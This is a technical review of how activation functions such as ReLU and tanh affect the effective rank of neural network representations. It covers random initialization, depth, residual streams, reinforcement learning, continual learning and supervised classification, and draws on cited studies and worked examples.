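In 2017, Pennington and Worah derived the limiting spectrum of a wide random layer and showed that it depends on the activation function only through the average squared output and the square of the average slope. For standard normal pre-activations, the average slope is a₁, so dividing the second number by the first gives the linear share in the table. They assumed activation functions with a mean of zero, so their spectra have no mean spike. Davis and Drusvyatskiy later kept the mean because functions such as ReLU have a nonzero mean in practice.

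### Depth in plain networks

The effect of one layer compounds when layers follow each other without skip connections. Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, start from a known formula for wide ReLU layers with random weights. If two inputs have cosine similarity ρ, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, their outputs have similarity

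(√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ)/π.

For perpendicular inputs, ρ is 0 and the output similarity is 1/π, which equals c. Applying the formula once per layer gives a similarity of 0.49 after two layers, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. Eventually all inputs point in the same direction. When many inputs of equal length all have similarity ρ to each other, one direction holds a share ρ of the squared total, so the uncentred stable rank falls from 3.1 after the first layer to 2.0 after the second and 1.15 after the tenth.

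This is rank collapse over depth, which *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (Meterez, Immer and colleagues, 2023) defines as outputs for different inputs becoming collinear. The definition concerns uncentred activations. In the example, the spread of the activations becomes small relative to their mean, but the inputs remain equally far from one another at every depth, so the centred activations of N inputs still spread evenly over N − 1 directions.

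A large mean can still slow training. As Nachum and colleagues explain, the gradient for a unit's weights is proportional to the activations it receives. If those activations are nearly the same vector for every input, each update moves the weights along nearly the same line, which makes it harder to learn to separate the inputs.

The similarity formula holds for fully connected layers but fails on natural images for convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Nachum and colleagues passed 200 random pairs of images from each of three standard datasets through an untrained convolutional ReLU layer with 100 filters. The output similarity stayed close to the input similarity, which they attribute to large areas of nearly uniform colour in natural images. When the images were Gaussian noise, the output similarity followed the formula. A collapse predicted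 from Gaussian inputs may therefore be much weaker on photographs.

### Normalization after the activation function

Subtracting the mean output after each activation function reverses the trend. This removes the constant part of the similarity between two outputs, which comes from a₀, so for small ρ the new similarity is about ρ times the linear share. Each ReLU layer then shrinks small similarities to about 73% of their previous value, and each tanh layer to about 93%.

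Joudaki and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for networks in which layer normalization follows each activation function. The normalization subtracts the average over the units and rescales the result to a fixed length. They use isometry to measure how close a set of inputs is to being perpendicular and equally long. Isometry is the geometric mean of the squared singular values divided by their arithmetic mean, so it is 1 when all the singular values are equal and 0 when any of them is zero. In the limit of infinite width, with Gaussian weights, the negative logarithm of isometry approaches zero exponentially with depth. The rate in their bound is a constant β, equal to 2 minus the linear share.

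For ReLU, β is about 1.27, so ten layers are enough to reduce the bound by a factor of ten. For tanh, it is about 1.07, and the same reduction takes about 34 layers. With a linear activation function, β = 1 and the bound guarantees no improvement. Duplicate inputs remain duplicates at any depth, so the theorem excludes them.

The experiments used few inputs relative to the width, such as 100 inputs in layers of 5,000 units. Inputs can all be perpendicular to each other only if they don't outnumber the units, so high isometry here is weak evidence of how much of a layer a large dataset would fill.

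Subtracting the constant a₀ from the activation function worked about as well as subtracting the measured average in each layer. This supports the view that layer normalization counters the collapse partly by removing the mean spike. Normalizing before the activation function instead of after it can leave the outputs far from perpendicular. In ten-layer networks, activation functions with a much larger β trained faster on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, but this correlation disappeared in deeper networks.

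### Why spikes add up in residual networks

In a residual network, each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a spike can build up even if no single block's output has an unusually large spike. Everett compared two kinds of block in untrained networks with 512 blocks and a 256-dimensional residual stream. One kind applies a single weight matrix and then the activation function. The other also applies a second matrix after the activation function, as the feed-forward blocks of transformers do. Both kinds rescale their input without centring it.

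When each block has one matrix, the outputs of the activation function go directly into the stream. ReLU outputs are never negative, so whatever a block's weights are, its average output has a component along the direction in which all units have equal values. The rest of the average depends on the weights and points in an unrelated direction in each block.

Everett shows that the cosine between the average outputs of two blocks is again c. Once the spike dominates the stream, normalization turns every input into almost the same vector, with all its entries equal. Each unit's pre-activation is then a single Gaussian number that depends only on the block's weights. Two blocks have independent weights, so the inner product of their average outputs is about D·m². The squared length of each average output is about D·s, so the cosine is about m²/s. The measured cosines were 0.320 for ReLU and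 0.188 for GELU, against predictions of 0.318 and 0.187, and they didn't depend on how far apart the blocks were.

The sum of vectors that share a direction grows in proportion to the number of blocks, while the sum of unrelated vectors grows only with the square root of that number. The spike therefore outgrows everything else in the stream. The entropy effective rank on unsquared values fell from about 59 after 32 blocks to 10 after 128 and below 3 after 512. Everett found the same collapse at widths from 128 to 1,024.

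A second matrix prevents this because it turns the shared direction into a different random direction in every block. The average cosine between blocks fell to 0.002, and the mean grew roughly with the square root of depth. This two-matrix network is the 256-unit network from the first section, in which one direction holds 70% of the squared total but the entropy effective rank stays near half the width. Tanh produced no spike that could align across blocks, and even a single matrix per block preserved the rank.

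The hidden layers of the two kinds of block have the same stable rank, so predicting whether spikes will build up over depth requires measuring more than one layer, for example by taking the cosine between the average outputs of different blocks.

Gated activation functions also avoid most of the problem. SwiGLU, for example, applies SiLU to one set of pre-activations and multiplies the result by a second set, computed with separate weights. The second factor is positive about as often as negative, so the mean is close to zero. Davis and Drusvyatskiy found that the stable rank of untrained SwiGLU layers grows in proportion to width, whereas with SiLU alone it cannot exceed 8.33.

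Normalizing a block's input doesn't remove the spike, because the activation function creates a new mean afterwards. Everett tested several arrangements in the ReLU network with one matrix per block.

| Normalization | Entropy effective rank after 512 blocks, as a share of width |
|---|---|
| Block input, rescaling only | 0.9% |
| Block input, centring and rescaling | 7.8% |
| Block output, rescaling only | 0.8% |
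| Block output, centring | 74.5% |

In the last two rows, the block input is also rescaled. Centring the input slows the collapse because it keeps the accumulated mean out of the next block, but only centring the output prevents the collapse.

The collapse had little effect on training in Everett's test. When the input to each block was rescaled, networks with one and two matrices per block reached CIFAR-10 accuracies within a percentage point of each other at every depth up to 1,000, even though the one-matrix network's representation started with an effective rank of about 2. Without rescaling, the one-matrix network failed at about 50 blocks and the two-matrix network at about 100, but Everett attributes this to the size of the activations, which grew twice as fast in the one-matrix network. CIFAR-10 is an easy task, so the collapse might hurt training on a harder one. The effective rank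 was also computed without subtracting the mean, which was large, so it may have been low even though useful differences between inputs remained.

### The rank of the Jacobian

Papers on initialization also report the effective rank of the input–output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The Jacobian's rank describes how the network responds to small changes around one input, while the rank of an activation matrix describes how the representations of many inputs are spread. The activation function affects the two ranks differently. For example, subtracting the mean output from ReLU removes its mean spike but doesn't change its slope, so that layer's derivatives stay the same.

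The absolute value has the lowest cap on stable rank in Everett's table, but its slope is always −1 or 1, so it never zeroes a derivative. ReLU has a slope of zero for about half of its pre-activations. In a feed-forward block with two matrices, the hidden layer must therefore be at least twice as wide as the stream for the block's Jacobian to have full rank, whereas with the absolute value it only needs to be as wide as the stream.

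Skip connections help the Jacobian because they add an identity matrix, which has full rank, to the derivatives of each block, but they don't stop a mean spike from building up in the stream. In Everett's networks with two matrices per block, the Jacobian's effective rank levelled off with depth when normalization came before each block, but collapsed when normalization came after the addition to the stream. Once the Jacobian's effective rank had fallen to 1 or 2% of the width, CIFAR-10 accuracy dropped towards chance. A collapsed representation didn't predict failure in these experiments.

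A high representation rank doesn't guarantee usable gradients either. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit over a batch of inputs, keeps the representations of different inputs from becoming collinear, but with Gaussian weights it also makes gradients grow exponentially with depth. Meterez and colleagues prove that random orthogonal weights, which preserve lengths and angles, avoid this growth while the representations still become perpendicular. Their proof covers a simplified form of batch normalization in networks with linear activation functions. In experiments, they obtained the same behaviour with some nonlinear activation functions by also adjusting the functions' shape.

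## Effective rank during reinforcement learning with ReLU and tanh

Before training, a ReLU layer and a tanh layer have nearly the same 99% threshold effective rank. After reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, their ranks can be very different. Most of the evidence comes from offline deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the total future reward from each possible action. "Offline" means the network learns only from recordings of earlier play, without trying out its own decisions.

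### Training on the network's own predictions

Q-learning constructs a target for each estimate by adding the recorded reward that followed the action to the future reward estimated by a slightly older copy of the network. Researchers call this bootstrapping. Each time the older copy is refreshed, a new round of targets begins.

Kumar and colleagues found that the threshold effective rank of the penultimate layer fell after an initial learning period on Atari games, simulated robot tasks and a small grid world. On Atari, it fell even with four times as much recorded data. When agents collected their own data instead, the rank fell earlier if they made more weight updates per step of play.

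Several control experiments suggest that bootstrapping causes the rank collapse. In the grid world, where the correct values are known, a network trained directly on them kept a much higher rank. Replacing the bootstrapped targets with the total rewards observed in the recordings (Monte Carlo returns) prevented the collapse. The collapse still occurred when the network was restarted from random weights in every round, so it doesn't depend on damage left over from earlier rounds.

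They explain the loss of rank in two steps. First, gradient descent favours strong directions. In a linear network with N layers, a singular value σ of the penultimate layer's feature map grows at a rate proportional to σ^(2 − 2/(N−1)), multiplied by how much growth in that direction would reduce the error. With five layers the exponent is 1.5, so if two directions are equally useful, one that is four times as strong grows eight times as fast. Second, bootstrapping compounds the loss of rank because the next round's targets come from a network that has already lost rank, and fitting them does little to restore the missing directions.

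The proof of the second step assumes that each round minimizes the fitting error plus a penalty on rank, which simplifies what gradient descent does. The networks in this analysis are also linear, so they can't have dead units, and the theory gives no reason for ReLU and tanh to behave differently.

Kumar and colleagues also added a training penalty on the difference between the largest and smallest squared singular values. The penalty generally raised the rank and improved the offline scores of standard deep Q-learning in all 16 Atari games they tested. They describe it as treating a symptom rather than the root cause.

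### Three phases of training

Gulcehre and colleagues ran the main direct test of activation functions in this setting. They applied the same threshold measure to the penultimate layer in three groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Default network | Units in the layer | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| bsuite | two fully connected hidden layers | 64 | 1 million |
| Atari | convolutional layers and one hidden layer | 512 | 2 million by default, up to 100 million |
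| DeepMind Lab | recurrent network with memory | 256 | 20,000 |

In ReLU networks on Atari, they identified three phases:

1. The rank falls abruptly within a handful of updates, sometimes to a single digit. The agent learns simple behaviour and scores poorly, but the fall does not make its score worse.
2. The rank rises and usually levels off, while the agent learns more complex behaviour and its score improves.
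3. The rank collapses again, often to 1, and the score often collapses with it.

Not every network goes through all three phases. The agent did on the game MsPacman, but on IceHockey, where the recorded player was poor, it never left the first. Networks trained on only 5% of the recordings also tended to stay in the first phase.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, largely determines which phase a network reaches by the end of training. Gulcehre and colleagues tried 12 learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01 for 20 million updates, ten times the usual length. The final rank was low at both ends of this range, because networks with the lowest rates were still in the first phase and those with the highest had already reached the third. A low rank at the end of training can therefore come from either phase, and only the curve over time shows which. Longer training also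 moved the highest ranks to lower learning rates, so an experiment that stops early can miss the late collapse.

### Replacing ReLU with tanh

On two Atari games, Asterix and Gravitar, Gulcehre and colleagues varied seven settings and estimated the average effect of each on the final rank.

| Change | Effect on final threshold effective rank |
|---|---|
| ReLU to tanh | +66.97 ± 7.13 |
| Learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 | −54.15 ± 7.54 |
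| Refreshing the older copy every 200 updates instead of 2,500 | −15.23 ± 8.21 |
| Adding a loss that favours flat minima | −10.05 ± 8.26 |
| Gravitar instead of Asterix | −9.41 ± 8.25 |
| Adding a self-supervised image loss | +8.09 ± 8.27 |
| 5% of the data instead of all of it | +5.11 ± 8.27 |

The activation function had the largest effect, equal to about 13% of the layer's width. The mean spike probably doesn't explain this effect, because it barely changes this measure. Unequal scales among the ReLU units may explain some of the difference.

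A network that learns ten times more slowly may not have left the first phase, which could explain the learning-rate result even though smaller updates kill fewer ReLU units. Dataset size had no clear effect on average, but very small datasets severely lowered the rank in the separate learning curves. Averaging over many configurations and two games can hide such differences.

On bsuite, the rank fell further with ReLU and sigmoid than with tanh, and it stayed relatively high with ELU (the exponential linear unit, which equals z for positive z and eᶻ − 1 for negative z). Dead ReLU units can't be the only cause, because the rank fell with sigmoid too. Sigmoid and tanh can produce the same centred representation, but they train differently because sigmoid's slope is at most ¼, compared with 1 for tanh, and its outputs are always positive. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences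 lowered the rank.

The DeepMind Lab task requires memory, so the agent used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries information from one time step to the next in a memory cell. The effective rank did not collapse with the standard tanh in the cell, but it fell to a small value by the end of training when ReLU replaced tanh. A feed-forward ReLU network also collapsed, but it lacks the LSTM's memory, so the swap inside the LSTM is better evidence of the activation's effect. Even the swap is weak evidence about an ordinary tanh layer, because an LSTM multiplies its tanh output by a second, learned factor.

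### Dead units and the late collapse

Each dead ReLU unit leaves a column of zeros in the activation matrix, so a layer of D units with η dead ones has a rank of at most D − η. The threshold effective rank never exceeds the exact rank, so it is also at most D − η.

Many dead units guarantee a low rank, but the rank can also be low without them. Suppose 400 of 512 units are dead and the threshold effective rank is 20. The dead units lower the maximum rank to 112, so the remaining drop to 20 must come from live units that duplicate each other or differ greatly in strength.

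The limit also depends on the sample, because a unit that fires on one input in 5,000 has about a 90% chance of appearing dead in the 512 rows that Gulcehre and colleagues used.

In Gulcehre and colleagues' Atari experiments, the number of dead units at the end of training correlated strongly with the final rank. Higher learning rates and smaller batches produced more dead units. A large or noisy update can kill a unit by pushing its pre-activation below zero for every input. On the bsuite task Catch, about 90% of the eigenvalues of the loss's second-derivative matrix were zero after 900,000 updates with ReLU. They attribute this to dead units, whose weights no longer affect the loss. With ELU, the eigenvalues were split almost evenly among positive, negative and near-zero values.

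Dead units can't explain the early fall in rank, because few units were dead in the first phase, when the rank was low. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that gradient descent first learns simple functions, which need few directions, but they regard the cause as unknown. The linear analysis by Kumar and colleagues shows how rank could fall without dead units, since a few fast-growing directions can come to dominate the rest.

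These results also show that bootstrapping is neither necessary nor sufficient for rank collapse. Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions without bootstrapping, kept its rank at the default settings, but with a high enough learning rate it also produced dead ReLU units and a collapse. The tanh LSTM did not collapse even though it was trained on bootstrapped targets.

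Bootstrapping seems to make rank collapse more likely. Networks trained on bootstrapped targets lost rank at lower learning rates than networks trained by behaviour cloning. In another experiment, Gulcehre and colleagues froze a partly trained agent and used it only to generate data, while a copy continued to learn. The copy's rank stayed flat with Q-learning and rose with Monte Carlo returns. A plausible explanation is that errors in bootstrapped targets cause disruptive updates, and ReLU makes the damage to individual units hard to reverse.

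### How saturated tanh units affect rank

If a saturated tanh unit outputs the same value, exactly −1 or +1, for every input, its column in the activation matrix is a multiple of the all-ones vector. Any number of such units therefore adds at most one to the rank of the uncentred matrix. Centring turns their columns into zeros, so they then add nothing.

A layer with L live units has an uncentred rank of at most L + 1 and a centred rank of at most L. A constant tanh unit reduces the layer's rank about as much as a dead ReLU unit does.

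Saturated units usually still vary a little, and the threshold measure on unsquared singular values gives this small variation a lot of weight. In the table's example, a layer has 512 uncorrelated tanh units and unlimited data. Of these units, 312 are unsaturated, with a standard deviation of 0.63, and 200 stay close to −1 or +1. The table compares the results when the 200 saturated units are exactly constant and when they vary with a standard deviation of 0.05.

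| Measure | 200 units constant | 200 units vary slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold effective rank, 99%, unsquared values, uncentred | 310 | about 470 |
| Threshold effective rank, 99%, unsquared values, centred | 309 | about 470 |
| Threshold effective rank, 99%, squared values, uncentred | 305 | 307 |
| Entropy effective rank, squared values, centred | 312 | 320 |
| Participation ratio, centred | 312 | 315 |

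The effective rank is high, at 470, even though 39% of the units hardly respond to the input. A high uncentred threshold effective rank therefore does not rule out saturation. In this example, squaring the singular values helps detect it, but centring doesn't.

No rank formula can detect saturated tanh units whose outputs switch between −1 and +1 from input to input, so finding them requires measuring the slope of tanh at each unit.

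### Dormant units in Atari agents

In *Hadamard Representation*, Kooi, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted saturated tanh units in deep Q-learning agents that collected their own data on eight Atari games. They call a unit dormant if its output is nearly constant. On average, 62% of the ReLU units and 39% of the tanh units in the last hidden layer were dormant. In a layer of 512 units, that leaves about 195 ReLU units and 312 tanh units that are not dormant. This difference is enough to produce a large gap in effective rank, and the tanh networks did have a substantially higher threshold effective rank, although they scored lower than the ReLU networks.

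Their test flags a tanh unit when its outputs are tightly concentrated around one value. For a bell-shaped distribution, the cut-off corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.02. Some flagged units may therefore still add to the threshold effective rank, as in the example above.

Kooi and colleagues argue that a saturated tanh unit does more harm than a dead ReLU unit. The dead ReLU unit outputs zero, while the saturated tanh unit outputs a constant that acts as an extra bias in the next layer. In the game Seaquest, dormant tanh units came to make a contribution to the reward estimates comparable to that of live units. The extra bias isn't necessarily harmful, however, because training can adjust the next layer's own bias to cancel it.

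The proposed remedy, the Hadamard representation, multiplies the outputs of two layers that have the same input but separate weights. With tanh, the product becomes constant only if both factors saturate, whereas with ReLU one dead factor makes the product zero. If the two factors failed independently, the share of dormant neurons would fall from 39% to 15% with tanh and rise from 62% to 86% with ReLU. The measured shares were 30% with tanh and 73% with ReLU. Both changed in the predicted direction but by much less, so the factors do not fail independently.

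The product also raised effective rank in continuous-control agents that already had almost no dormant units, so rank can increase for reasons unrelated to unit death. Multiplying two functions of the input makes the layer more nonlinear, and before training, more nonlinear units are less correlated.

### Collapse in tanh policy networks

Tanh networks can lose rank too. *No Representation, No Trust* studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains one network to choose actions and usually a second one to estimate rewards. The paper reports that the rank of the action-choosing network fell on five of six Atari games, all with ReLU. On four simulated robot tasks, the rank fell on all four with ReLU and on three with tanh.

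This seems to conflict with the results of Gulcehre and colleagues, but the studies differ in several ways. The PPO agents generated new data throughout training, and the researchers measured rank on the current data, so some of the change in rank may reflect different inputs. They also applied the 99% threshold to squared singular values. As the table above shows, squaring discounts tanh units that have almost stopped varying, while the unsquared version may still count them. A tanh layer's rank could therefore fall under the squared version and look stable under the unsquared one.

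In every task, the pre-activations of the recorded layer grew during training. Large pre-activations saturate tanh units, and large negative ones make ReLU units output zero. More passes over each batch of data accelerated both this growth and the fall in effective rank. In the worst cases with ReLU, every unit in the layer died, and the network gave the same action probabilities in every state.

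The researchers then penalized changes in the pre-activations between one batch of experience and the next. This reduced the number of dead units and raised the rank. The result, from a network that does not train on its own reward estimates, supports the view that uncontrolled pre-activations contribute to collapse.

### Loss of plasticity

A network trained on many tasks one after another can become worse at learning new ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, which is a decline in performance on old tasks.

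Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained ReLU networks on up to 800 versions of the MNIST digits, each with the pixels in a different random order. The networks had three hidden layers, with 2,000 units each in the main experiment. Their accuracy on new versions first improved and then declined. At one learning rate, up to 25% of the units were dead by the end. The entropy effective rank, computed from unsquared singular values and averaged over the layers, also fell. For other experiments, the paper reports the 99% threshold effective rank but calls it "stable rank".

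Effective rank and plasticity do not always change together. Shrink and Perturb, which repeatedly shrinks all the weights and adds a little random noise, almost eliminated the loss of plasticity, although the effective rank was lower than with ordinary training. Dropout left the rank, the weights and the number of dead units about the same but made the loss of plasticity worse. By contrast, continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a few of the least useful units, preserved both plasticity and a high rank.

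Dohare and colleagues compared activation functions only on a much smaller problem, using networks with five hidden units and slowly changing inputs. The error eventually rose with all six functions they tried: sigmoid, tanh, ELU, leaky ReLU, ReLU and SiLU. It reached the level of a linear model with ReLU and tanh, but rose less with ELU. They did not report rank for this comparison, so it can't show whether the functions that lost more plasticity also lost more rank.

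*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Lillo and Cheney, 2025) compares 11 activation functions on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Each network learned the classes either all together or in successive groups. The table shows the average accuracy for seven of the functions.

| Activation function | All classes together | Classes in sequence |
|---|---|---|
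| ReLU | 72.1% | 24.4% |
| Leaky ReLU | 72.0% | 28.6% |
| Leaky ReLU with random slope | 73.7% | 33.0% |
| GELU | 72.5% | 20.9% |
| SiLU | 73.2% | 24.4% |
| tanh | 66.5% | 26.4% |
| sigmoid | 58.8% | 25.5% |

Tanh did worse than ReLU on the ordinary task but slightly better on the sequence. GELU had the lowest accuracy on the sequence even though its slope is nonzero for most negative inputs. Forgetting also lowers accuracy in this setting, so the last column doesn't measure plasticity alone.

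For leaky functions, the best slope on the negative side was between about 0.6 and 0.9, far steeper than the 0.01 common in practice. With slopes near zero, about 45% of units were inactive by a broad definition that includes very weak outputs. With slopes near 1, few units were inactive, but accuracy fell again as training became unstable. The "effective rank" that Lillo and Cheney plot in these experiments describes a matrix of gradients rather than activations, so its spikes at steep slopes do not show that the layers used more dimensions.

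They also tested recovery from saturation by multiplying all pre-activations by a constant between 0.25 and 2 for one epoch (a pass through the data) every ten epochs. They counted a unit as saturated when its slope was below 0.001. Sigmoid and tanh networks failed to recover in about half of the runs, compared with about 13% for leaky functions, whose slope never reaches zero.

A leaky ReLU unit whose pre-activation is always negative still receives a gradient and can recover, but its effect on some measures of rank may be close to that of a dead unit. With a negative-side slope of 0.01, its output has one ten-thousandth of the variance it would have on the positive side, where the slope is 1, so it contributes almost nothing to measures based on squared singular values. Such units are also linear functions of the previous layer's outputs, so after centring, any number of them can add at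 most as many directions as the previous layer has.

Concatenated ReLU avoids complete unit death in another way, by outputting both max(0, z) and max(0, −z), one of which is always positive unless z is zero. Using both outputs doubles the number of columns in the activation matrix, so if the rank is higher than an ordinary ReLU layer's, the extra width may be the reason. Kooi and colleagues compared only the scores of concatenated ReLU and their own method on 51 Atari games.

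Measures of unit activity have a similar weakness. A common test labels a unit dormant when its average output is small, which works for dead ReLU units but not for saturated tanh units, whose outputs are as large as tanh allows. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that the size of a unit's output is often a poor guide to its capacity to learn in networks with varied activation functions and normalization. Resetting the units that such a test selected did not restore learning in one advanced vision-based agent. Recording each unit's variance and average slope along with the effective rank would distinguish dead units from saturated ones, and both from leaky units that have small outputs but can still learn.

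## Effective rank during supervised training with ReLU and tanh

On classification tasks with fixed labels, tanh layers can learn lower-dimensional representations than ReLU layers, the reverse of the result on Atari games. The main evidence comes from Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), who trained small networks on artificial tasks in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*. They did not measure effective rank, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

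### The four-cluster task

The simplest task has four cluster centres, drawn at random in a high-dimensional space. Each input is a noisy copy of one centre. Clusters 1 and 2 share one label, and clusters 3 and 4 share the other. The network has one hidden layer, and only the weights into that layer are trained. The output weights stay fixed at +1 or −1, although training them too made little difference.

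A network can solve this task by keeping all four clusters apart or by merging the clusters that share a label. To tell these solutions apart, Alleman and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could read other labelings from the hidden layer, such as clusters 1 and 3 against 2 and 4. They also computed kernel alignment. This takes the centred representations of all inputs, forms the matrix K of their inner products, and compares two such matrices:

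alignment = Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁²)·Tr(K₂²)).

Target alignment compares the hidden layer with the labels, and input alignment compares it with the inputs. A value of 1 means the two geometries are the same apart from scale and rotation.

Both kinds of network learned the trained label well. Tanh layers had high target alignment, and untrained labelings became harder to read from them during training. ReLU layers had high input alignment, and untrained labelings became easier to read from them.

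### Why ReLU units specialize

The difference comes from the slope of the activation function. Take a hidden unit whose output weight favours the label of clusters 1 and 2. Each training step changes its incoming weights w by an amount proportional to

Δw = Σ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ,

where xᵢ is a cluster centre, f′ is the slope and εᵢ is the prediction error times the output weight. For this unit, ε is positive for clusters 1 and 2 and negative for clusters 3 and 4. Alleman and colleagues assume that the errors are equally large for all clusters, which is reasonable for such a symmetrical task. In a linear network the slope is always 1, so w only ever moves along x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, the direction that separates the labels. A growing preference for cluster 1 over cluster 2 therefore requires unequal slopes.

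The slope of ReLU is 1 for clusters that activate the unit and 0 for the others. Suppose the random initial weights make the unit respond to cluster 1 but not to cluster 2. Cluster 2 then contributes nothing to the update, and w moves towards x₁. Random centres in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so this movement hardly changes the response to cluster 2, and the unit comes to respond only to cluster 1.

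A tanh unit learns most from inputs that it responds to weakly. If its pre-activation is 2 for cluster 1 and 0.5 for cluster 2, tanh has slopes of 0.07 and 0.79 at those points, so cluster 2 has about 11 times as much influence on the update. The weaker response grows toward the stronger one, and the unit ends up responding to both clusters in much the same way.

To find out which feature of tanh matters, Alleman and colleagues tested a ReLU capped at 1, which is flat at both ends like tanh but has a kink at zero. Networks with this function behaved almost identically to tanh networks. Shifting ReLU to make it linear around zero had only a modest effect. The second flat end therefore explains most of the difference between tanh and ReLU networks.

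### What this implies for rank

After centring, four cluster means span at most three dimensions, while a code that contains only the binary label spans one. A simplified version of the mechanism gives a rough estimate for ReLU if the centres are perpendicular, there is no noise, and each unit responds equally to every cluster that still activates it. With random initial weights, a quarter of the units respond to both of their favoured clusters, half to exactly one, and a quarter to neither. Training pushes the last group away from the remaining clusters until they are dead.

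The variance of the cluster means along the label axis is then three times the variance along each of the other two axes. This gives a participation ratio of 25/11, or about 2.3, compared with 1 for a tanh layer that encodes only the label. The quarter of units that are dead do not lower the rank of a wide layer, because a few live units are enough to span three dimensions.

Target alignment is a poor substitute for effective rank. This simplified ReLU layer has an alignment of 0.90, but other layers with the same alignment could have a participation ratio between 1 and 2.3.

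The activation matrix also contains the noise around each cluster mean, which can account for most of the measured dimensionality. If the label direction has variance 10 and a hundred other directions have variance 0.1 each, the cluster means span one dimension, but the participation ratio is 4 and the entropy effective rank on squared values is 20. The ordering of the cluster means therefore holds for the whole layer only if ReLU and tanh pass similar amounts of noise.

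### Separability, noise and the number of labels

The contrast between tanh and ReLU depends on the task. Alleman and colleagues varied how easily a linear boundary could separate the labels. The arrangements ranged from four equally distant cluster centres to a square with same-label clusters at opposite corners, which no linear boundary could separate by label. In the square, neither kind of network produced a label-like representation. With even slight linear separability, tanh layers discarded most of the input structure, whereas ReLU layers became more label-like only gradually and always kept clear traces of the inputs.

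As noise during training increased, tanh layers switched abruptly from representations that resembled the labels to ones that resembled the inputs. The switch required more noise when the labels were easier to separate. Noise had much less effect on ReLU layers. A tanh layer could therefore have a lower effective rank than a ReLU layer on clean data but not on noisy data.

The number of labels also matters. In another experiment, the network had to predict two labels for each of four clusters, with label pairs (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Tanh layers again matched the label geometry more closely than ReLU layers. In ReLU layers, about half of the units were connected to both outputs, and these units responded mainly to a single cluster. Here the specialization came from the output weights as well as the random initial input weights.

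To extend the simplified calculation to this task, assume that each unit connected to both outputs responds to a single cluster or dies. The variances for ReLU are then in the ratio 3:3:2, with the two label axes the strongest, which gives:

| Task with four clusters | Participation ratio, tanh | Participation ratio, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| One binary label | 1 | 2.3 |
| Two binary labels | 2 | 2.9 |

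The gap narrows because the labels span more dimensions. With enough independent labels, a layer that matches them exactly needs as many dimensions as one that keeps every cluster separate.

The alignment result held in larger networks. With 32 clusters and five labels, the final-layer representations of tanh networks with five or ten hidden layers resembled the labels more closely than those of ReLU networks, especially on the harder of two tasks. Convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, showed the same pattern on two image datasets when Alleman and colleagues merged ten classes into five labels.

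Recurrent networks are a partial exception. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained recurrent networks to respond to either motion or colour, depending on a cue. Tanh networks kept more information about the irrelevant stimulus than ReLU and sigmoid networks did. The tanh units saturated, which blocked that stimulus from the output but left it in the representation. Sigmoid units also saturate at both ends, yet sigmoid networks resembled ReLU networks on this task, so two-sided saturation does not always produce a label-like code.

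### Direct measurements are scarce

Few studies directly measure effective rank in supervised networks to compare ReLU with tanh. Gowda and Mittal come closest, with a large set of training runs that included both functions. They found no significant difference in the odds of learning the task between GELU and either ReLU or tanh, after adjusting for other settings and for how the rank changed during training. This result does not show which function produces the lower rank.

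Their measurements do show that rank can fall a long way while a network improves. In one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the entropy effective rank on unsquared values, averaged over the layers, fell by 80%:

| Epoch | Test accuracy | Mean entropy effective rank | Mean stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 165.9 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 77.0% | 64.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 86.5% | 44.8 | 2.6 |
| 300 | 90.4% | 33.1 | 3.0 |

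Stable rank rose slightly over the same period, so even the direction of the change depends on the formula.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) cites a 2021 finding that the rank of ReLU representations falls during training. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) compared six activation functions and found that training changed the weights in fewer directions with ELU, GELU and SiLU than with ReLU and its leaky variants. The comparison did not include tanh, and weights that change in few directions can still produce high-rank activations.

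### Neural collapse

In neural collapse, low rank accompanies success. Papyan, Han and Donoho described the phenomenon in 2020 in classifiers trained well beyond the point where they fit their training data. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) summarizes its four properties:

1. The last-layer representations of all inputs in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
2. The centred class means become equally long, with equal angles between every pair.
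3. The weights of the final classifier line up with the class means.
4. The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

With K classes, the centred class means span K − 1 dimensions. *Position* (2025) gives the example of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes therefore occupy nine dimensions regardless of the last layer's width. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) prove that within-class variation and error on new data can vanish together in certain three-layer networks when the data are well separated. A rank of nine on CIFAR-10 can therefore be a sign that the network has learned the task.

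ReLU networks can collapse too, even though their units specialize in the four-cluster task. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves that two-layer ReLU networks with small initial weights reach a form of collapse if inputs from the same class are positively correlated and inputs from different classes are negatively correlated. On such data, a unit that moves towards one input also responds more strongly to the rest of its class, so it specializes in a class instead of a cluster. Each class ends up on its own line from the origin, perpendicular to the others. Inputs can still lie at different distances along a line, so the centred rank can be K instead of K − 1.

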